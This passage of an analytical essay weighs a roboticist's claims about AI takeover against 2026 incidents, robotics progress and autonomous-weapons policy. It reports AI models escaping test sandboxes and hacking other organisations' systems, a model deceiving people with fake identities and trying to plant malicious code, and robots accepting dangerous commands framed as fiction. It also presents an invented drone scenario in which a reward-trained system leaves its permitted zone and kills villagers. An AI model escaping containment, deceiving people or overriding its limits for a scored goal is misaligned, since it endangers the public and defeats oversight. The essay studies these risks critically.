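Several incidents in the summer of 2026 are relevant to this dispute. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their leading models had escaped a "sandbox", a closed testing environment, and hacked into other systems, according to Egan's *Godfather of AI*, a CNN report from August. Meta then disclosed that one of its AI agents had hacked into another organisation's systems. Egan writes that the escaped agents caused real-world damage.

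These incidents count heavily against Jackson's unstated premise. Machines did something harmful that their makers had not intended, and their behaviour can be explained without supposing that they were angry or conscious. They also chose their own steps towards a goal, which is agency in the sense that matters for safety. Jackson said he had never seen a hint of agency in GPT-3, and he may have been right, but these models clearly showed it.

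The incidents are much weaker evidence that a machine wants power. A model may leave its test environment only because doing so helps it finish its task. A break-in during a test also falls far short of control over a society.

At a conference in Las Vegas that August, experts disagreed about how to describe such behaviour. Egan quotes the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expected "more and more complex intentions" as models get smarter. Ben Goertzel, who had teased the nurse robot Grace in Geneva, called the models amoral rather than evil, saying, "They're just trying to complete their goals." Jackson could agree that the models aren't evil, but he could not accept Goertzel's claim that they have goals.

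Goertzel also said that the models didn't know they were cheating. That may be true of the break-ins, but Egan describes another case that is harder to explain as confusion. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. One would expect a system pursuing a goal despite human objections to use deception, though a single case can't show that the model had a lasting aim of its own.

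Fei-Fei Li, another prominent computer scientist, shared a panel with Hinton and objected to "doomerism". She called AI a double-edged sword that does harm when people use it badly. That is a sensible description of most tools, but it doesn't fit the summer's incidents well, because nobody was using the models against the organisations they entered.

### Muscles, motors and the robots of 2026

Jackson's point about muscles came from experience. Wade's *Imitation game*, an account of The Engineer's 2022 visit to Falmouth, reports that the team went through six prototypes of Ameca's shoulder and still couldn't match the full human range. But a robot doesn't need human muscles to take over a human job, as Jackson's dishwasher shows. His company was working on another example at the time of the visit. It had built an industrial arm that could handle up to 10 kg and had discussed warehouse work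 with several major supermarkets.

Robot software changed faster than robot motors. Damion Shelton, the head of Agility Robotics, told Halpern in 2023 that its two-legged robot Digit, combined with a language model, could probably already do more than he would have bet six months earlier that it could do in ten years. By 2026 many new robots ran on foundation models, which are large AI systems trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, explains that engineers used to write a fixed routine and put the machine in a cage, whereas a robot with a foundation model can take an instruction to clean up a spill, interpret the particular kitchen and make up a plan on the spot. Jackson's description of a simple bit of code doesn't fit such a machine.

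The results are impressive but uneven. Barez describes a humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record, although it followed a pre-mapped track with a support crew behind it. In 2025 a robot took more than two and a half hours. IBTimes UK's *China's Humanoid Race Moves From Demos to Factory Floors* (2026) reports that humanoids were also moving from demonstrations into factories.

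Homes and hospitals are harder settings for robots. Barez points out that no factory bench test can predict what a robot with a foundation model will do when it encounters a new object in a messy human environment. IBTimes UK's *China Can Build Kung FU Robots* (2026) also describes unfamiliar objects and changing surroundings as a major barrier to useful work.

Jackson's "nowhere near" was fair in February 2022 but is now out of date for some factory jobs, though not yet for a cluttered home. None of these results is evidence of what a robot intends. A machine can do factory work reliably without any aim beyond the task, and a model that would be clumsy in a robot's body could still be dangerous on a computer network.

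Barez and his colleagues found that AI-controlled robots refused openly violent commands but accepted dangerous ones that the researchers presented as fiction. The bad intentions came from the people giving the orders, despite the article's title. Barez's kettle example is closer to Russell's argument. A robot tilts a kettle the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so it could scald the child simply by misjudging the scene. Barez therefore wants safeguards that work even when the model is wrong, such as an emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

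Another physical limit on takeover, which Jackson doesn't mention, is that AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. As long as they do, a system that got rid of people would soon stop working, and one that only took control would need their cooperation. Capable robots would weaken this protection. Chinese firms shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK. But that July, most humanoids were still working in confined industrial spaces such as car factories and warehouses, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). They were far from able to run a power grid without human help.

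## Human misuse and weapons as the danger Jackson points to

In remarks that Science Times paraphrased in March 2022, Jackson said people should worry about software and what it controls, and called putting AI in charge of weapons a "terrible idea". He thought drones were the thing to worry about, because armed forces use them to drop bombs and don't use humanoids. He added that Engineered Arts did no defence work and wasn't interested in any.

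These remarks suggest that Jackson considers human misuse a greater danger than a machine takeover, but he doesn't seem to have said so in any interview. The closest thing to an explicit ranking came when Ameca called misuse its "biggest concern" on stage, as Mobile Marketing Magazine reported, but a language model generated those words. Jackson's remark about software could mean that he worries about badly written programs as well as people with bad intentions.

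### Who chooses the purpose

Jackson told Youd and Fortune that robots only follow their programming and that language models have no intentions. These claims also support an argument about misuse. If both are right, a machine that kills people serves a purpose that a person chose. That person is then responsible for the deaths, and preventing more of them means restraining people, since the machine has no motives to change.

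The argument works for an ordinary armed drone, whose pilot picks the target and fires from a distance, but it fits badly with Jackson's objection to AI control of weapons. If an AI system did only what people programmed it to do, a careful army could program it well and would have little to fear. His objection makes more sense if the system might fire at something nobody told it to attack. He could have had another reason, such as that AI would let a dictator kill more people with fewer willing soldiers, but Science Times gives none.

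Responsibility is also harder to assign when software makes some of the decisions. An officer can say that the software chose the target, the manufacturer can say that the officer misused the product, and the programmer can say that nobody foresaw the situation. Software Engineering Daily's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a podcast interview with a researcher on the law of war, covers this "accountability gap". The gap doesn't refute Jackson, because all of these excuses come from people, and a law could specify in advance who is responsible for what. Without such a law, it may be impossible to say which people are responsible, even if some are.

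### Refusing to build weapons

If the danger lies with people, governments can ban or limit certain weapons, courts can punish unlawful attacks, and companies can refuse to build the machines. Jackson has publicly taken only the last of these steps, for his own company. He does not appear to have called for a treaty or a law, although he thinks AI control of weapons is a terrible idea and would presumably welcome a ban on it.

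His refusal of defence work is believable. The closest thing to military work in Engineered Arts' published timeline is a 2020 animatronic of the former Indian president Dr Kalam for a military museum in Nagpur, which was a museum commission like many others. But the company gave up little by refusing, since its robots were stationary entertainers that nobody was likely to buy as weapons. The refusal also dates from before the company restructured and raised new money in 2024, and it doesn't bind the present owners.

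Companies whose robots can walk had more to give up by ruling out weapons. In October 2022, seven months after Jackson's remarks, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots and asking the rest of the industry to do the same. Engineered Arts did not sign the letter.

The letter did not reassure Oreskovic (2022), who wondered in *Is it too early to worry about killer robots?* why the companies suddenly felt the need to write it. One likely reason was a video of a four-legged robot with an automatic rifle strapped to its back. The robot looked like a Boston Dynamics model, but apparently someone in Russia had made it, and the pledge can't stop people who never signed it. Oreskovic also points out that Boston Dynamics began with US military funding and designed products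 for the battlefield before it turned to civilian customers, and it could change direction again. The letter did not object to technologies that governments already used for defence, so it did nothing about the drones that worried Jackson.

### Drones, targeting software and humanoids

Jackson was right in 2022 that drones were the more urgent worry. The Next Web's *3 reasons why the internet is freaking out* (2021) had already asked, in the week of Ameca's launch, why a robot that blinks disturbs people more than combat drones and AI machine guns. Drones came before humanoid robots because a machine built for a specific job doesn't need a human form, just as a dishwasher doesn't need arms. In July 2024, Jackson asked Bartneck and Allan, "why be human when you can be superhuman?" He was talking about factories, but the question applies equally well to drones, which can fly over trenches.

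However, his remark covers machines that differ in how much a person decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack, so a drone that drops a bomb when its pilot presses a button isn't one. Targeting software is a less clear case because it suggests targets for a person to approve. An officer who has ten minutes for each target can check the evidence, but one who has ten seconds does little more than press a button.

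Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, an opinion piece from about 2024 by the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt, describes both kinds of system. Hunt answers the title's question with "it's happening now". Hunt writes that a growing number of drones in the Russia-Ukraine war were autonomous, and that Israel had allegedly used AI to choose thousands of targets in Gaza, often with little or no human supervision.

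The evidence from November 2026 is more modest. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that armed forces in a few conflict zones have deployed drones able to strike independently, but that there has been no widespread rollout. Activists have reason to stress how far such weapons have spread, so their statement that use is still limited is worth taking seriously.

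Armed forces are moving in that direction. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Armed forces want AI largely for its speed. Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2023 that AI "improves our decision advantage", according to Scientific American. If one army's software can pick targets in seconds, an enemy that waits for human approval may lose its guns before it can fire them. Each side then has a reason to drop human approval, even if both would prefer to keep it.

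Palmer Luckey, who founded the American weapons maker Anduril, says that if AI becomes a core part of warfare, it will certainly kill people who should not have died (Gizmodo, *Palmer Luckey Says It’s a ‘Certainty’ That Future AI Will Kill*). He therefore wants humans to stay "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision. Luckey sells military AI, so he had no commercial reason to exaggerate its failings.

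The same pressure could lead governments to give AI control over nuclear weapons. Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a report on AI safety that the US State Department released, told Scientific American that this is less likely than giving AI control over conventional weapons. But he could imagine it happening if leaders, fearing that an enemy's AI-made disinformation would fool them, came to trust a machine's judgement more than their own. Even the hostile AI in Jackson's remark about warheads would need someone to connect it to them, unless it broke in. James Cameron, who directed the *Terminator* film that Jackson blames for much of the fear, also objects to combining AI with weapons, especially in nuclear defence, according to Newser's *James Cameron Warns of 'Terminator-Style Apocalypse'* (2025).

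Jackson's claim that armed forces don't use humanoids needs some qualification. In 2017, Russia released a video of its humanoid FEDOR firing pistols, and the American start-up Foundation has since promoted its humanoid, Phantom, for military work. Neither is evidence that armed forces use humanoids, though, and it is uncertain how far any army has gone in testing them.

Robert Riener, a roboticist at ETH Zurich, told Bartneck and Allan that humanoids or other robots could work in war zones, on Mars and in the deep sea. He also mentioned search and rescue. Jackson mocked that use in the same episode, saying it "always comes up" because nobody can object to saving lives. Jackson is right that an inventor can justify almost any machine this way. But soldiers often fight in buildings with stairs and doors, where a human shape would be at least as useful as in a warehouse.

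### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on rules. The UN has adopted a resolution on the subject, which Quartz mentioned in May 2024 when it contrasted such weapons with Ameca. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A few days before the November 2026 session, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be "another missed opportunity".

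Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Ireland, had proposed starting formal negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the delegates carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc.

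At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, although the eventual rules could still be binding.

ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement". That is generous, because UN secretary-general António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement, the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year, and the outcome provided neither. Jackson argues that the remedy is up to people, but several of the governments that would have to apply it did not want to.

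### When a commander delegates to a machine

The argument from misuse is weakest when a person hands a decision to a machine and the machine then departs from its instructions. Suppose an officer has to hold a bridge overnight and sends out armed drones controlled by an AI system. The officer lawfully orders the system to destroy armoured vehicles inside a marked zone and attack nothing outside it.

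During training, the developers gave the system one point for each vehicle it destroyed and took away two whenever it left the zone. When they tested it with a single fleeing vehicle, it stayed in the zone because a chase would have left it one point worse off. That night, a column of five vehicles retreated across the boundary. Destroying all five would earn a net three points, so the system followed the column and fired on it in a village, killing residents.

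The attack depended on a human decision, the officer's choice to delegate, but nobody chose to attack a village, so this isn't misuse. The system detected the boundary and crossed it because its training had made destroying vehicles count for more than respecting the boundary, which is misalignment. If it had misread the map, that would have been an ordinary error.

Small changes to the story give different answers. If the officer had ordered an attack on the villagers and the system had obeyed, that would be plain misuse. An enemy who hacked the drones would also be misusing them. In a 2017 open letter to the UN, quoted by DW, technology leaders warned of both "weapons that despots and terrorists use" and weapons "hacked to behave in undesirable ways". If the officer had instead known that the system left its zone in 2 of 100 trials and sent it on 50 missions anyway, one breach would be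 the expected result. The officer would be reckless and the system misaligned, so an investigator would have to blame both the decision and the design.

The bridge example is invented, as is the drone that turns on its operator in a US Air Force colonel's thought experiment, which NTD reported in June 2023. AI models did, however, break into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. They had no weapons, but they went beyond what their makers intended.

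Punishing the officer would not correct the scoring. Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College, compares a trained AI system to a well-trained dog that follows commands reliably but can still chase a squirrel. Because training can fail in this way, Jones recommends guardrails that limit what the system can do, as control rods limit a nuclear reactor. A separate device that disarmed the drones at the edge of the zone would have saved the village. Jones adds that badly designed guardrails can also fail, citing Chernobyl.

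Misuse and misalignment therefore need partly different remedies, even when both contribute to the same deaths. Jackson's blunt objection to AI control of weapons would help with both, and it is better than his claim that robots only do what they're programmed to do. An army that followed his advice would avoid accidents like the one at the bridge and would not give a murderous officer a machine that obeys him.

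### Whether misuse should come first

Someone could accept all this and still prioritize misuse because it is already happening. The computer scientist Nick Jennings says in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Nick Jennings FREng FRS* that attackers already use generative AI to build better cyberattacks. He would aim safeguards at how people use AI systems rather than the underlying technology.

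Documented harm is a good reason to act now, and it gives regulators real cases to learn from. But the amount of documentation reflects how well we know a risk, not how bad it could become. Since the break-ins of 2026, misuse is also no longer the only one of the two dangers with a record. Safeguards on use alone could miss the fault at the bridge, because the officer used the system for exactly what its makers built it to do.

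Work on one risk need not displace work on the other, and some people do both. Stuart Russell, who argues that a machine could cause a catastrophe without malice, was the sole witness at a House of Lords hearing on AI in weapons in June 2023 (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, which warns about superhuman AI with the wrong goals. He also criticised the Geneva compromise, complaining to reporters that states had settled for talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

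The two causes could still compete for limited money and political attention, but that doesn't seem to have been the problem in Geneva. Advocacy groups there blamed Russia above all, and ABC News explains that Russia, the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons want fewer limits on building them.
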